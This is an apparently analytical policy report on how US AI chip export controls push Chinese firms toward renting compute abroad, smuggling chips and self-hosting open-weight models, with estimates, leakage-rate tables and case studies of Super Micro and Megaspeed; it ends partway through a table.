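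The rentals of unknown size are probably larger than those with figures. ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, works with the American company Oracle on a cluster in Johor, the Malaysian state that borders Singapore. ChinaTalk calls the cluster's size the biggest variable in the estimate of Chinese rentals. ByteDance also reportedly gets access to Nvidia chips through a company called Aolani Cloud. Tan writes that ByteDance and Alibaba have trained their latest large language models on Nvidia chips in Southeast Asian data centers.

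Alibaba's arrangement in Malaysia is hard to trace. Citing documents that Bloomberg reviewed, The Next Web reports that Alibaba deals with Megaspeed through a Singaporean shell company, which belongs to a Cayman Islands entity that Alibaba ultimately owns. Alibaba apparently avoided dealing with Megaspeed directly even though renting was considered legal. Other companies may have done the same, in which case the published cases are a small and unrepresentative sample.

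There is much less evidence of rentals inside the United States, even though the law was clearest there. Tan thinks some probably take place, but that Chinese firms prefer other countries because the US government can collect intelligence more easily at home. US surveillance law allows the government to obtain information about foreign customers from American cloud providers. Chinese companies may therefore accept some legal uncertainty abroad in return for more privacy.

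Tan also questions whether rentals matter much for individual companies. INF Tech's 2,300 chips are enough to fine-tune a leading model but, according to Tan, orders of magnitude too few to train a new one. This argument seems right for INF Tech but less so for Tencent, which rented more than six times as many chips in one contract, and it probably doesn't apply to ByteDance at all.

The INF Tech and Tencent contracts add up to about 39,000 H100e. Any estimate of the national total is much higher, so it depends mostly on clusters that nobody outside the companies has counted.

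### How much computing power China rents

In May 2026, King (2026), in *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?*, put the amount between 670,000 and 9 million H100e. King arrives at the upper figure by subtraction:

- Chip companies sold about 20 million H100e worldwide from 2022 to the end of 2025, according to data from Epoch AI, a research institute.
- About 16 million remain after removing sales to China and to companies that don't offer cloud services.
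- About 11 million remain after removing the computing power that US frontier labs use.
- About 9 million remain after sorting through the smaller buyers and removing those that don't rent out their chips.

Nine million H100e is all the computing power that was commercially available to rent. It is a ceiling rather than a plausible estimate, because Chinese companies could reach it only if nobody else rented any. The lower figure comes from rentals that journalists and other public sources have reported. King considers it close to the actual amount if those reports are accurate.

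ChinaTalk's supply-side estimate covers all the computing power available to Chinese companies, whether they own it or rent it:

| Source | Median H100e | Range | Share of total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal purchases from foreign companies | 460,000 | 395,000–570,000 | 16% |
| Smuggled chips | 452,000 | 193,500–1,345,000 | 16% |
| Chips from Chinese companies | 904,000 | 560,000–1,100,000 | 32% |
| Rented abroad | 1,026,000 | 600,000–1,800,000 | 36% |
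| Total | 2.8 million | 1.8–4.8 million | 100% |

On these figures, renting provides more computing power than any other source. It adds about 57 percent to the 1.8 million H100e that Chinese companies own. King estimates that a million rented H100e would add 80 percent or more, which implies that the companies own fewer, at most 1.3 million.

The estimate of rentals comes from a Monte Carlo simulation, in which a computer repeatedly picks a random value for each uncertain quantity and adds the values up, producing a range of totals. Zakaria chose a range for each known project, such as the Johor cluster and those of Tencent and Alibaba in Southeast Asia. He added ranges for American, European and other Asian data centers, based on tender documents and press reports, and then a multiplier for undiscovered rentals. The simulation combines these judgments consistently but can't make them more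 accurate, and the multiplier in particular is a guess.

A single news story can therefore change the results substantially. When prosecutors' allegations about a $2.6 billion smuggling scheme became public, the estimate of smuggled chips for 2025 from ChinaTalk's similar simulation rose from 240,000 to 312,000 H100e. News about the size of the Johor cluster could easily change the rental estimate substantially too.

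Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) gives some support to the table's estimate of the computing power China owns, but it doesn't check the estimate of what China rents. Its median estimate for smuggled chips is 660,000 H100e, about a third of China's total computing power. If that figure replaces ChinaTalk's, Chinese companies own about 2 million H100e, and 660,000 is a third of that. The share of rented chips would fall only slightly, to 34 percent.

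Nick Corvino's companion article for ChinaTalk, *How Much Compute Does China Have? A Demand-Side Analysis*, bases its estimate of computing needs on the work that Chinese AI systems do. It estimates that chatbots, business software, recommendation algorithms, surveillance and other inference would keep 237,000 H100e running around the clock. Because chips that serve users are busy only about 55 percent of the time, this work requires 431,000 H100e.

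For training, Corvino starts from the 2.8 million chip-hours that the Chinese developer DeepSeek disclosed for its V3 model and adds 50 percent, because he suspects that labs understate their use. He then estimates how many such runs China's large and small labs carry out each year, and calculates that training requires another 128,000 H100e. The two needs total about 558,000 H100e. He assumes that only 20 percent of Chinese AI chips are in use at any moment, since many are in transit, in reserve or waiting between training runs. Dividing 558,000 by 0.2 gives about 2.8 million H100e, the same total as the supply-side estimate.

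This match is weaker than it looks because it depends on the assumption that 20 percent of the chips are at work. At 10 percent, the demand-side total would be 5.6 million, and at 30 percent it would be 1.9 million. Corvino calls this sensitivity "dire". The 20 percent figure is also meant to describe chips that China has bought, but more than a third of the supply-side total is rented chips. Companies have good reason to keep rented chips busy, and those chips don't spend months in transit. Assuming a higher rate for them would lower the demand-side total, and the two estimates would no longer agree.

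The two articles are also hard to reconcile on training. If Chinese companies rent a million H100e mainly to train models, it is odd that all the training in China's AI industry would need only 128,000. The companies may train far more than Corvino assumes, much of the rented capacity may serve users or sit idle, or the estimate of rentals may be too high.

Cloud providers could settle much of this, but the four major American ones would not tell ChinaTalk what share of their computing power serves Chinese companies. The US government may not know either. When BIS issued its rule on remote access, it did not quantify the practice, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Rule Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing Abroad* (2026). For now, about a million H100e is a reasonable central estimate, but there is a real chance that the true figure is as low as half that or as high as double.

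### Did the controls cause the renting?

AI developers commonly rent computing power. King's subtraction implies that US frontier labs use about 5 million H100e at cloud providers, although no export control stops them from buying chips. Chinese developers would surely rent some of their computing power even without controls, so the fact that they rent is not evidence that the controls pushed them to do so.

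Tencent and Alibaba operate large clouds in China, so it is unusual for them to rent from other providers abroad. Without the controls, they could have put B200s in their own data centers and rented them to other Chinese companies. The chips also fit the explanation that the controls pushed developers abroad, because both contracts with known numbers are for Blackwells, which no Chinese company can lawfully buy.

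Serving foreign users could explain some of the renting abroad. Servers near customers in Indonesia or Brazil respond faster and can help a company comply with local rules on personal data. This is probably important for ByteDance, whose TikTok has users around the world. The BIS rule of November 2026 exempts commercial recommender systems, such as those of social media companies and online shops, on the grounds that they don't pose the same security threat.

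But the reports about Alibaba, ByteDance and INF Tech concern training, which doesn't have to happen near customers. Foreign users don't always require foreign servers either, since DeepSeek serves its large international audience from hardware in China. Training abroad on restricted chips is therefore the clearest sign of displacement. However, the same cluster can train a model one month and serve users the next, so the million H100e can't be divided neatly into displaced training and ordinary foreign business.

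The Jakarta company had its Chinese tenant before it bought the servers. According to Tan, Chinese customers have reserved much of the new capacity in Southeast Asia on contracts of five to seven years. So operators are building data centers for Chinese companies, in places where those companies might otherwise have had little reason to put their largest clusters. This makes it more likely that the controls moved the investment, though we can't tell from a long contract why the customer signed it.

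The rise in Southeast Asian chip imports is weaker evidence, because National Law Review gives no quantities and the region's data center industry is growing quickly anyway. Tan cites more than $21 billion of investment by large American cloud companies in Malaysia, Indonesia and Thailand, and a forecast that the market for space in shared data centers will grow 42 percent faster there than in the rest of the world.

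Counting only Chinese growth above this general growth as displacement would understate the effect, because the general growth already includes much of it. As The Next Web points out, Chinese demand is itself a big driver of the boom. A better comparison would be with developers in Japan, South Korea or India that could buy any chip they wanted. If they increased their foreign rentals almost as quickly as Chinese developers did, the controls would matter less than they appear to. Neither King nor ChinaTalk makes this comparison.

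The timing is weak evidence of displacement. The best-known contracts became public in late 2025, after sales of the H20 had stopped, when the pressure to rent should have been strongest. But Nvidia began to ship Blackwells in large numbers only in 2025, so nobody could have rented thousands of them much earlier. Journalists may also not have looked for such contracts until the contracts became controversial.

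Beijing's own policy is the hardest alternative explanation to rule out. Tan writes that the Chinese government has increasingly required technology companies to use domestic chips, has reacted coolly to American offers of the H200, and is reportedly considering its own limits on chip imports. A company under this pressure might rent Nvidia chips abroad even if Washington allowed it to buy them.

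The H200 offers a partial test of whether US controls cause the renting, because Chinese companies can buy it under US licences. King reports that these licences allow up to 75,000 chips per customer (75,000 H100e), more than twice what Tencent rented through its Japanese provider. In April 2026, ChinaTalk described the Chinese orders as stuck in "regulatory limbo". If Chinese companies still rent H200s abroad when US licences are available, Beijing's limits are a more likely cause than Washington's. The US ban on Blackwells is enough to explain why Chinese companies rent those chips abroad, but lifting it might not bring them to China if Beijing then blocked them.

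The case for displacement is strong for Blackwells that Chinese companies use for training, and much weaker for capacity that serves foreign users. For H200s, the case depends on which government is the real obstacle. The November 2026 rush doesn't help distinguish between these explanations, because companies would try to protect capacity they valued, whatever their original reason for renting it.

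### A rough leakage rate

Existing estimates can set some limits on the leakage rate for renting. Chinese customers legally bought about 0.4 million H100e from the first controls to April 2025, and very little in the rest of that year. The table assumes that without the controls they would have bought 10, 20 or 30 percent of the 20 million H100e sold worldwide, which makes the fall in purchases 1.6, 3.6 or 5.6 million. It also assumes, for now, that the controls caused all of the rentals.

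| China's share of world purchases without controls | 0.6 million rented | 1.03 million rented | 1.8 million rented |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.38 | 0.64 | 1.13 |
| 20% | 0.17 | 0.29 | 0.50 |
| 30% | 0.11 | 0.18 | 0.32 |

In the middle case, a leakage rate of 0.29 means that at least 71 percent of the intended effect survives renting, provided that a rented chip is no more useful than an owned one. Smuggling would reduce that share further. But if half of the rentals would have happened anyway, every number in the table halves, and the possible range extends from about 0.05, where renting undoes almost none of the controls' effect, to 1.13, where it undoes all of it.

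Better counts of rented chips would solve only part of this problem. Moving from the lowest to the highest estimate of rentals triples the leakage rate, but lowering the assumed share of world purchases from 30 to 10 percent raises it even more. That share is a guess about what the market would look like without controls, so auditing cloud providers could not reveal it.

It is also uncertain how well rented chips work as a substitute. ChinaTalk doubts that Chinese companies can use distant chips for large training runs, because of the communication delay. This is hard to reconcile with reports that Alibaba and ByteDance train models in Southeast Asia. The argument also seems technically doubtful, since during training the chips exchange most of their data with one another inside the data center and very little with China. A reader of the ChinaTalk article suggested that Chinese restrictions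 on sending user data abroad are a bigger obstacle, which is plausible.

Tan considers the cloud more than sufficient for training frontier models, intelligence analysis and most commercial purposes, but not for autonomous weapons or real-time battlefield decisions, which need chips on site. The quality factor, q, could therefore be close to 1 for a chatbot company and much lower for some military users. If the main aim of the controls is to slow the Chinese military, renting may undermine them less than one would expect from the total number of chips. But the military could still benefit from a model that a company trained abroad and brought home.

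If companies did reserve extra capacity in November 2026, rentals were unusually high just before the new rule took effect, and a simple before-and-after comparison would exaggerate how much the rule reduced them. A baseline from before July 2026, when Kimi K3 drew Washington's attention to renting, would be safer.

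## Do checks on cloud customers push them to buy chips instead?

Checks on cloud customers probably push few of them to buy chips, though this rests more on argument than on observation because governments have barely applied broad checks. An identity check costs little compared with the computing power, so the customers with the strongest reason to switch are those a provider would refuse. Many of these are Chinese companies that cannot lawfully buy Nvidia's best chips either, and their alternative to renting may be smuggled hardware. Smugglers have already moved large quantities of chips into China, but they did so while Chinese companies could still rent abroad, so cloud checks can't have been the main cause.

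### The 2024 proposal

In January 2024 BIS proposed a rule requiring US companies that rent out computing infrastructure, and foreign firms that resell their services, to verify the identity of each foreign customer and its ultimate owners. These firms would also have had to record details such as addresses and sources of payment, certify their procedures to the Commerce Department every year, and report any foreign customer whose rental could train a large AI model capable of helping with cyberattacks.

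Cloud providers and their trade associations objected to the cost of the checks and to the amount of personal data they would have to collect. They also warned that foreign customers would move to competitors outside the United States. That would be relocation, since those customers would still be renting. Buying servers is a much bigger step, and few customers have a reason to take it while another provider will rent to them without the checks.

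BIS had not adopted the proposal when the Biden administration left office in January 2025. President Trump then revoked the executive order behind the reporting duty. That order had also set the 10^26 FLOP threshold for developers. The identity checks were based on an older order, which Trump had signed in January 2021, so the revocation did not remove their legal basis.

BIS has since chosen a narrower approach. Its November 2026 rule requires data centers and chip suppliers to scrutinize customers, according to MeriTalk's *Commerce, Justice Detail Megaspeed Probe; AI Chip Controls Tighten*, but it focuses mainly on companies from Macau and D:5 countries. The rule is weeks old and gives existing rentals a 90-day grace period, so nobody can yet compare customers' behavior before and after it.

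### The case for checks at the cloud

Egan and Heim argued for such checks in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (2023), a few months before BIS's proposal. Their main point is that a government cannot take back a chip after export or control what the buyer does with it, whereas a cloud provider can cut off a customer at any time. The provider also knows how much computing power each customer uses, because it bills by the chip-hour. Regulators can therefore allow small jobs on the cloud and stop large ones, but when they restrict chip exports they have to guess in advance which chips will end up in a large cluster.

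Their scheme would apply only to customers whose total computing exceeds a threshold, which the government would revise as training became more efficient. Providers would verify these customers' identities, look for fraud, keep records, and report anyone who matches a government profile of high-risk customers. Providers would also have to cooperate with one another, since a customer could otherwise avoid the checks by staying below the threshold at each of several companies. Egan and Heim suggest adding export rules to stop companies on the Entity List, the US government's trade blacklist, from renting more than the threshold amount. They oppose a complete ban on Chinese customers, arguing that it would reduce American providers' market share and encourage China to rent elsewhere or rely entirely on its own chips.

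The threshold makes a shift to buying chips more likely in one respect, because it exempts small customers, who would struggle to buy and run their own servers, and covers the largest developers, who could do so much more easily. As a partial solution, Egan and Heim suggest that the term "compute provider" could include companies that use large amounts of their own computing power. These companies would have to monitor themselves and keep records as a cloud provider does, so buying chips would no longer exempt them from the rule.

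This would work less well than checks by a separate provider, because a developer has little incentive to report itself. It would also work only if the developer were within reach of US law. The paper presents the idea as a possible domestic measure and leaves the details to further research.

If customers did switch to buying chips, the leakage rate would understate the problem, because the government would lose the power to cut off their access to computing.

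### When owning costs less than renting

An owner pays for a server whether or not it is busy, while a customer who rents on demand pays only for the hours used. Owning becomes cheaper once the chips are busy for a large enough share of the time, called the break-even utilization:

break-even utilization = hourly cost of owning a chip ÷ hourly price of renting one

The Singapore cloud company Megaspeed imported at least $4.6 billion of Nvidia hardware containing at least 136,000 chips, according to Bloomberg figures cited by Epoch AI. That puts the purchase price at roughly $34,000 per chip, including the server around it, or $0.97 per hour over an assumed four years of service. Electricity, space, staff, repairs and interest add an assumed $0.63, so owning a chip costs $1.60 per hour.

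Tencent's $1.2 billion contract for 15,000 B200s gives an idea of rental prices. It works out at $80,000 per chip, or about $3 per hour if the contract lasts three years and $1.80 if it lasts five. Customers who rent on demand usually pay more than those who commit for years. Megaspeed's imports also included a mixture of chips, and B200s alone would cost more to buy. The following figures are therefore an illustration rather than a guide to current prices:

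| Rental price per hour | Break-even utilization | With a 10% compliance surcharge | With a one-month delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| $2 | 80% | 73% | 74% |
| $3 | 53% | 48% | 49% |
| $4 | 40% | 36% | 37% |

The last column assumes that the customer rents for a year and that each month of waiting costs it as much as a month's rent.

At a rental price of $3 per hour, a 10 percent surcharge lowers the break-even point for buying from chips being busy 53 percent of the time to 48 percent. Only customers between those two levels would gain a reason to buy, because busier customers already had one and less busy customers would still save money by renting. A change in the rental price from $2 to $4 per hour affects the break-even point far more than the surcharge does.

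Actual checks would probably add less than 10 percent to a large customer's cost of renting, because much of the work is the same whether the customer rents ten chips or ten thousand. Suppose that verifying a company costs $20,000 a year and the provider passes on the full cost. A customer with 1,000 chips that are busy half the time uses about 4.4 million chip-hours a year, so the check adds less than half a cent to the price of each. A customer with eight chips that are busy 30 percent of the time uses only about 21,000 chip-hours, so the check adds $0.95. Even with that increase, buying breaks even only if the chips are busy about 40 percent of the time, so this customer would still lose money by buying. Under a scheme with a high threshold, it wouldn't face the check.

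The delay from an identity check is a weak reason to buy chips, partly because buying takes time too. The customer has to order servers, wait for delivery, and find a building with enough power. Buying would be faster only if the check took longer than all of this.

But if no provider will rent to a customer at any price, utilization no longer matters, and the customer will buy chips whenever they are worth more to it than they cost. So checks push customers to buy chips mostly when they lead providers to refuse service, or when customers would rather leave than reveal who they are.

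### Who can switch

A company with millions of users needs computing power day and night, and it can afford engineers and a data center. Nick Corvino estimated for ChinaTalk that chips serving users are busy about 55 percent of the time, which would put such a company just above the break-even point at $3 per hour. It could also buy enough chips for its steady demand and rent more at busy times. A cloud rule would then displace only part of its computing.

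Egan and Heim consider it impractical for most AI developers to build and maintain their own data centers. A university group that trains a model twice a year would leave its servers idle for months, and a start-up that may not exist in two years can't sensibly commit to four years of hardware. If checks put such users off, they would be more likely to look for another cloud provider, pay for a model API or do less AI work than to buy chips.

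For Chinese companies, the choice also depends on what they may lawfully buy. A large developer that loses its rentals abroad can buy chips from Huawei and other Chinese makers, or Nvidia's H200 if the US and Chinese governments both allow it. This would be lawful displacement from cloud to chips, and for a national champion it may be the most important kind. But other Chinese companies already want these chips, so a developer that buys more may leave fewer for them. China's total computing power would rise only if factories or importers supplied more chips.

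Epoch AI estimates that smuggled chips can sell for one and a half to two times the manufacturer's price. That would raise the hourly cost of owning in the example from $1.60 to between $2.10 and $2.60. The owner would then have to use the chips 70 to 86 percent of the time to break even against renting at $3 an hour. A commercial developer that could lawfully rent abroad therefore had little financial reason to buy smuggled chips, which also carried legal risk.

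Some buyers bought chips anyway, probably because they could not rent or did not want their data on foreign machines. Khaleej Times reports, citing procurement records, that a Chinese university with close ties to the military bought H200s in October 2026 despite being on a US export blacklist. Checks on cloud customers would change little for buyers like this. They would matter more for ordinary companies that now rent, and the size of the existing smuggling trade gives some idea of how many of those companies smugglers could supply.

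### How many chips smugglers bring into China

Epoch AI estimates the total smuggled through 2025 at 660,000 H100e, with a 90 percent range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. Nobody can count smuggled chips directly, so it makes one estimate from chips that leave the lawful supply chain and another from sellers inside China, where trading in these chips is legal.

| | Chips leaving lawful supply | Chips on sale in China |
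|---|---|---|
| Starting point | Alleged cases from 2024 and 2025, about 282,000 H100e | 38 to 150 sellers in 2024, 20 to 200 in 2025, each with an estimated yearly volume |
| Main correction | Only about 25% of such cases come to light | About 82% of smuggled chips go through such sellers |
| Median estimate | 530,000 H100e | 700,000 H100e |
| 90% range | 180,000–1.6 million | 230,000–2.3 million |

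The estimate from alleged cases also allows for false or exaggerated claims, and for diverted chips that never reached China. Its weakest input is the share of cases that journalists and prosecutors uncover. Epoch AI puts this share at 25 percent, based partly on detection rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud, but considers anything from 10 to 80 percent possible.

The seller-based estimate uses a method from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank. It multiplies the number of sellers by the number of chips each handles, which could be from about 200 to 12,000 a year. A few very large sellers could therefore account for most of the total, and journalists might miss them.

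Epoch AI combines the two estimates by averaging random draws from each, with more weight on the alleged cases. The combined range, 290,000 to 1.6 million, is narrower than either original range. That makes sense if the errors in the two estimates are independent, but several cases appear in both, and both rely heavily on the same kind of investigative reporting, so the true uncertainty is probably wider.

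Two cases, Super Micro and Megaspeed, make up about 252,000 of the 282,000 H100e in the list of alleged cases, or 89 percent. Neither has led to a conviction. Without them, the total would be under 30,000 H100e, although the evidence from sellers in China would still point to a substantial trade.

### Does smuggling depend on legal supply?

If smuggled chips replace lawful ones, smuggling should rise when governments restrict lawful supply and fall when they relax the restrictions. The same would apply to rentals, which are also a lawful supply of computing power. The history of chip controls partly supports this.

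Epoch AI estimates that smugglers moved chips equivalent to 159,000 H100s into China in 2024 and 480,000 in 2025, and attributes part of the increase to changes in export controls. In April 2025 the United States began requiring licences for the H20. The Financial Times reported that smugglers brought in more than $1 billion worth of AI chips over the next three months. When the United States lifted the restriction in July, demand for smuggled chips appeared to fall. China then limited H20 imports, and it is unclear whether smuggling recovered.

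However, the chip buyers wanted most during those months was the B200, which they could never legally buy in China. It was also new, so demand for it might have grown in 2025 even if H20 sales had continued. Epoch AI's figures fit this explanation, because much of the growth in smuggling between 2024 and 2025 came from smugglers switching to more powerful chips. Measured in H100e, smuggling tripled, but the number of chips rose by only about two-thirds, from 169,000 to 280,000.

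So smuggling probably responds to legal supply, but nobody has measured how strongly. It is also unlikely to replace most overseas rentals quickly. ChinaTalk's central estimate of those rentals is about a million H100e. At their 2025 rate, smugglers would need more than two years to replace that amount, even if every chip went to companies that had lost their rentals. They could expand, but they would have to find more suppliers while governments were watching the trade more closely.

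Tighter cloud rules could also raise the price of smuggled chips. Companies that lost their rentals would bid against existing buyers, some of whom would get fewer chips. An analyst who counted all of the former renters' smuggled chips as additional would therefore overestimate the leakage rate.

### The Super Micro case

In March 2026 US prosecutors charged Yih-Shyan "Wally" Liaw, a co-founder of the American server maker Super Micro, and two others with conspiring to divert servers containing Nvidia chips to China. The prosecutors allege that a company in Southeast Asia bought about $2.5 billion of servers from Super Micro in 2024 and 2025, and that a large share of them went to China. Khaleej Times reported in November 2026 that the defendants had not been convicted.

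The $2.5 billion is the value of the purchases, and nobody has shown that all the hardware was smuggled. According to Epoch AI, the indictment states specifically that servers worth $510 million reached China in April and May 2025. The indictment also says most of the servers the company ordered at the defendants' direction ended up there. Epoch AI therefore assumes between half and all of the hardware reached China.

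The full $2.5 billion corresponds to about 141,000 H100e, and $510 million to about 29,000 if the mix of chips was the same. The higher number could still be right, but leaving out Megaspeed, even the lower one is larger than all the other cases on Epoch AI's list combined.

The case is one of several. The Department of Justice (2026), in a joint statement with the Commerce Department, says prosecutors have charged 17 defendants in six chip-smuggling investigations under the Trump administration. Charges are better evidence than press reports because prosecutors expect to have to prove them in court. But charges also depend on where investigators chose to look, so a rise in charges could mean more smuggling, more enforcement, or both.

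### Megaspeed

The same chips can be rented to Chinese customers or smuggled into China. Alibaba, for example, reportedly uses Megaspeed's chips in a Malaysian data center, which is renting. Moving those chips to China would be smuggling.

The main reason for suspicion is that Megaspeed imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, but Nvidia's inventory found equipment equivalent to only about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. Bloomberg's reporting suggests that the missing chips, about 50,000 of them, may have gone elsewhere. Epoch AI estimates that they would be equivalent to around 111,000 H100s. But the gap does not establish where the chips went. Some may have been in storage, or at a site that Nvidia had not yet counted. Epoch AI allows for this by including zero in its range for the number diverted. If the missing chips are still in Malaysia, an estimate of smuggling that includes them is counting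 chips that could be rented out.

Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told a Senate committee in December 2026 that Nvidia staff had visited Megaspeed's data centers and found no evidence of diversion. Under further questioning, he said staff had the impression that Megaspeed did not want them to look at some boxes of uninstalled chips. Nvidia's general counsel then stopped shipments to Megaspeed, according to Malaysiakini's *Nvidia didn't find evidence chips sent to M'sia diverted* (2026).

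Huang also conceded that smugglers were bringing computers with Nvidia chips into China (Mollman, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*, 2026). This admission deserves more weight than his defense of Megaspeed, because it goes against his company's interests. He said the diversion happens among the customers of Nvidia's customers' customers (The Korea Times, *Jensen Huang acknowledges Nvidia chip smuggling in bruising Senate hearing*, 2026). In his written testimony, *Statement of Jensen Huang* (2026), he said that he had not believed Megaspeed was diverting chips to China and that Nvidia would continue to investigate.

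Three governments are investigating the company:

| Country | What investigators are looking into | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Possible export control violations | Criminal investigation under way, no charges announced; Megaspeed is on the trade blacklist |
| Singapore | Whether servers declared for Malaysia went elsewhere | Insufficient evidence of false declarations by former chief executive Alice Huang; inquiries into Megaspeed and six other people continue |
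| Malaysia | Whether Megaspeed's subsidiary Speedmatrix re-exported chips | Investigation under way, subsidiary not cleared |

The US investigation began in 2024, long before the scandal. According to the Justice Department, the Commerce Department asked Nvidia for its sales records in May 2025. In June, Nvidia put Megaspeed on its no-sell list. That month, US and Singaporean officials also inspected Megaspeed and interviewed Alice Huang. The Justice Department then took over the criminal case.

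In Singapore, police warned Alice Huang for giving inaccurate information about her role, and the government has barred her from returning, according to HeadTopics' *US says Megaspeed probe began in 2024 over export control breaches*. The Korea Times' *Malaysia probes Megaspeed subsidiary over possible AI chip diversion* (2026) reports that Malaysia announced its investigation on November 13. Speedmatrix did not need a permit to bring the chips into Malaysia, but since July 2025 anyone exporting high-performance American AI chips from the country has needed one. Megaspeed denies diverting chips illegally and says it has hired a law firm to count its hardware.

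In late November, Bloomberg reported that Chinese loan documents listed Blackwell equipment at a Shanghai data center linked to Alice Huang. The equipment included a GB300 NVL72, a rack of 72 chips that can weigh more than 1.5 tons. Jensen Huang had once claimed that such systems were too big to smuggle. Bloomberg matched the rack's serial number to a product made by Taiwan's Gigabyte, according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia Blackwell tech used at China site tied to Alice Huang*. TechSpot's *Gigabyte says server with banned Nvidia chips found in Shanghai was shipped* (2026) reports that Gigabyte later said it had shipped the server to Malaysia.

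This is strong evidence that at least one rack reached China despite the controls, but it isn't evidence that Megaspeed sent it there. The company that pledged the rack as collateral provides services to Megaspeed, but Bloomberg found no sign that Megaspeed itself had diverted the equipment, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *Nvidia's Blackwell chips found at China data center linked to Alice Huang*. A rack of 72 chips would account for less than 0.2 percent of the 50,000 missing ones.

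Even if investigators prove the whole case against Megaspeed, it won't show that cloud checks cause smuggling. Nvidia stopped selling to the company in June 2025, 17 months before BIS issued its rule on remote access. Any chips that left Megaspeed's data centers before the rule left when Chinese customers could still rent them there.

### The stockpiling of November 2026

The closest thing to direct evidence comes from November 2026. Traders and intermediaries in China began to stockpile restricted Nvidia chips while Chinese companies were seeking more rented capacity abroad, according to two unnamed people cited in a Khaleej Times story. At first sight, the traders and intermediaries seem to have been preparing for customers who could soon lose their rentals.

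But the two people said buyers feared a US crackdown on smuggling itself, which would make the chips scarcer and more expensive. Traders would then want to build up stocks even if nobody expected the rules on renting to change. Both motives could easily have operated together, and the report gives no prices or quantities that might help separate them. Chips in a trader's warehouse also don't yet provide computing power to anyone.

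Clearer evidence may come in February 2027, when the grace period for existing rentals ends. If displaced renters start buying smuggled chips, both prices and the number of chips sold should rise. If a crackdown on smuggling is the main cause, prices should rise while the number sold falls. Former renters might also buy more Huawei chips, which fear of a crackdown would not easily explain. Researchers would need to record prices and the number of chips sold before the rentals end, ideally separating sales to former renters from sales to existing buyers.

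## Do usage policies on model APIs push users to run models themselves?

Usage policies on model APIs probably push some people to open-weight models, most likely for role-play and sexual content, but nobody has measured how many. Usage data show that open models are popular for these purposes, but don't show whether their users left a closed service because of its rules. Many of these users pay another company to run the model instead of running it themselves. Anyone who switches to an open model has to accept a weaker one, because the best open models of 2026 trailed the best closed ones by roughly two to seven months. An API restriction can therefore delay misuse of a new ability, but probably not for long.

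Most of these restrictions come from companies rather than governments. A usage policy is the part of a provider's terms that prohibits certain uses of its model, such as writing malware or, at many providers, producing sexual content.

### What a provider can no longer do

A closed model is one whose developer keeps the weights private. Its developer has several kinds of control over how people use it, and most of them disappear with self-hosting:

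| Control | With an API | With self-hosting |
|---|---|---|
| Seeing requests | The provider can log requests and scan them for misuse | Only the user sees them |
| Refusing requests | The model's training and separate filters can both block an answer | Only the training remains, and users can often undo it |
| Closing accounts | The provider can cut off a customer at any time | There is no account to close |
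| Updating safeguards | A fix reaches every user at once, and the provider can withdraw the model | Users choose whether to install a new version, and old copies keep working |

A developer that releases a model's weights permanently loses control over how the model is used, according to *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, a 2026 study by the UK government's AI Security Institute. Anyone can then copy the weights, pass them on and run them on private systems that nobody monitors.

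Many companies also offer an option between a closed API and self-hosting by running open-weight models on their own servers and selling access to them. The host can see requests and could refuse them, but the model's developer can't, and a customer who dislikes one host's rules can often find the same model at another. Someone who moves from a closed API to a hosted open model is still using a model service, so this move, unlike a move to self-hosting, isn't displacement between layers.

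### What self-hosting costs

The largest open models have around a trillion parameters. Even compressed to 4 bits per parameter, the weights take up 500 gigabytes, more than six H100s can hold, so a user would normally rent a server with eight. At $3 per chip-hour, roughly what Tencent would pay for B200s under a three-year contract, the server costs $24 an hour, or about $17,500 for a month of constant use. Someone who needs the model for one afternoon would pay around $100. This is far too little computing to attract attention under a customer-checking scheme aimed at large training runs, such as the one Egan and Heim proposed.

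Small models are much cheaper to run. One with 14 billion parameters takes up about 7 gigabytes in a 4-bit format and fits on an ordinary gaming graphics card. SentinelLABS's *Silent Brothers* scanned self-hosted servers and found that models with 8 to 14 billion parameters were the most common size, present on 26 percent of the machines, and that 4-bit formats made up 72 percent of the formats it observed.

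The user of a small model gives up more ability. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, a list of the institute's findings, includes an August 2025 estimate that models small enough to run on a consumer graphics card match the best models of a year earlier or less. Installing one takes little skill, since free programs such as Ollama automate most of the process. Running a trillion-parameter model across eight chips is harder, but well within a competent engineer's ability.

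### How far behind the open models are

For most users, the weaker model is probably a bigger drawback than the hardware. Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into one capability score and compares when open and closed models reached the same level. In May 2026 it reported that the most capable open models had been an average of four months behind closed models since January. The difference in scores was similar to the one between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. In October 2025 Epoch AI had estimated a lag of three months, so the overall gap has not clearly narrowed.

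These estimates are less precise than they look. Epoch AI gives Kimi K2.6, an open model from April 2026, a score of 151.6, with an uncertainty range of 148.4 to 159.3. That range includes the scores of both GPT-5, from August 2025, and GPT-5.5, from April 2026. A one-month difference between two estimates therefore means little, although errors that affect every model equally would cancel out and averaging over several models helps.

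*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures the gap with a different index. It counts the days from when a publicly available closed model first scored at least as high as an open model to when the open model's weights became public. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when Moonshot released its weights on November 4, 2026, and 93 days behind by December 3. Users of open models fall further behind every day until a better one appears, so the gap at release understates their usual lag. Raschka adds that developers may have reached the same scores earlier with models they kept private.

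AISI tested two Chinese open models, Z.ai's GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek's V4-Pro, on cyberattacks. It gave each model five attempts at each of 70 short tasks, such as finding a flaw in a program, ranging from beginner to expert level. It also had the models try to carry out whole attacks on simulated networks without help. The main attack has 32 steps across about 20 machines, and AISI estimates that it would take a human expert around 20 hours. Each model tried it ten times.

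On the short tasks, GLM-5.2 performed about as well as Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, released four months earlier. On the simulated network, it got only as far as Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. DeepSeek's V4-Pro did worse on the network, falling below a model that was seven months older and not among the best even when it was new. AISI's headline range of four to seven months therefore applies to the best open model, not to open models in general.

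In October 2026, Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, reported a similar gap for GLM-5.2's successor on Epoch AI's own cyber index:

| Measure | Open model | Months behind |
|---|---|---|
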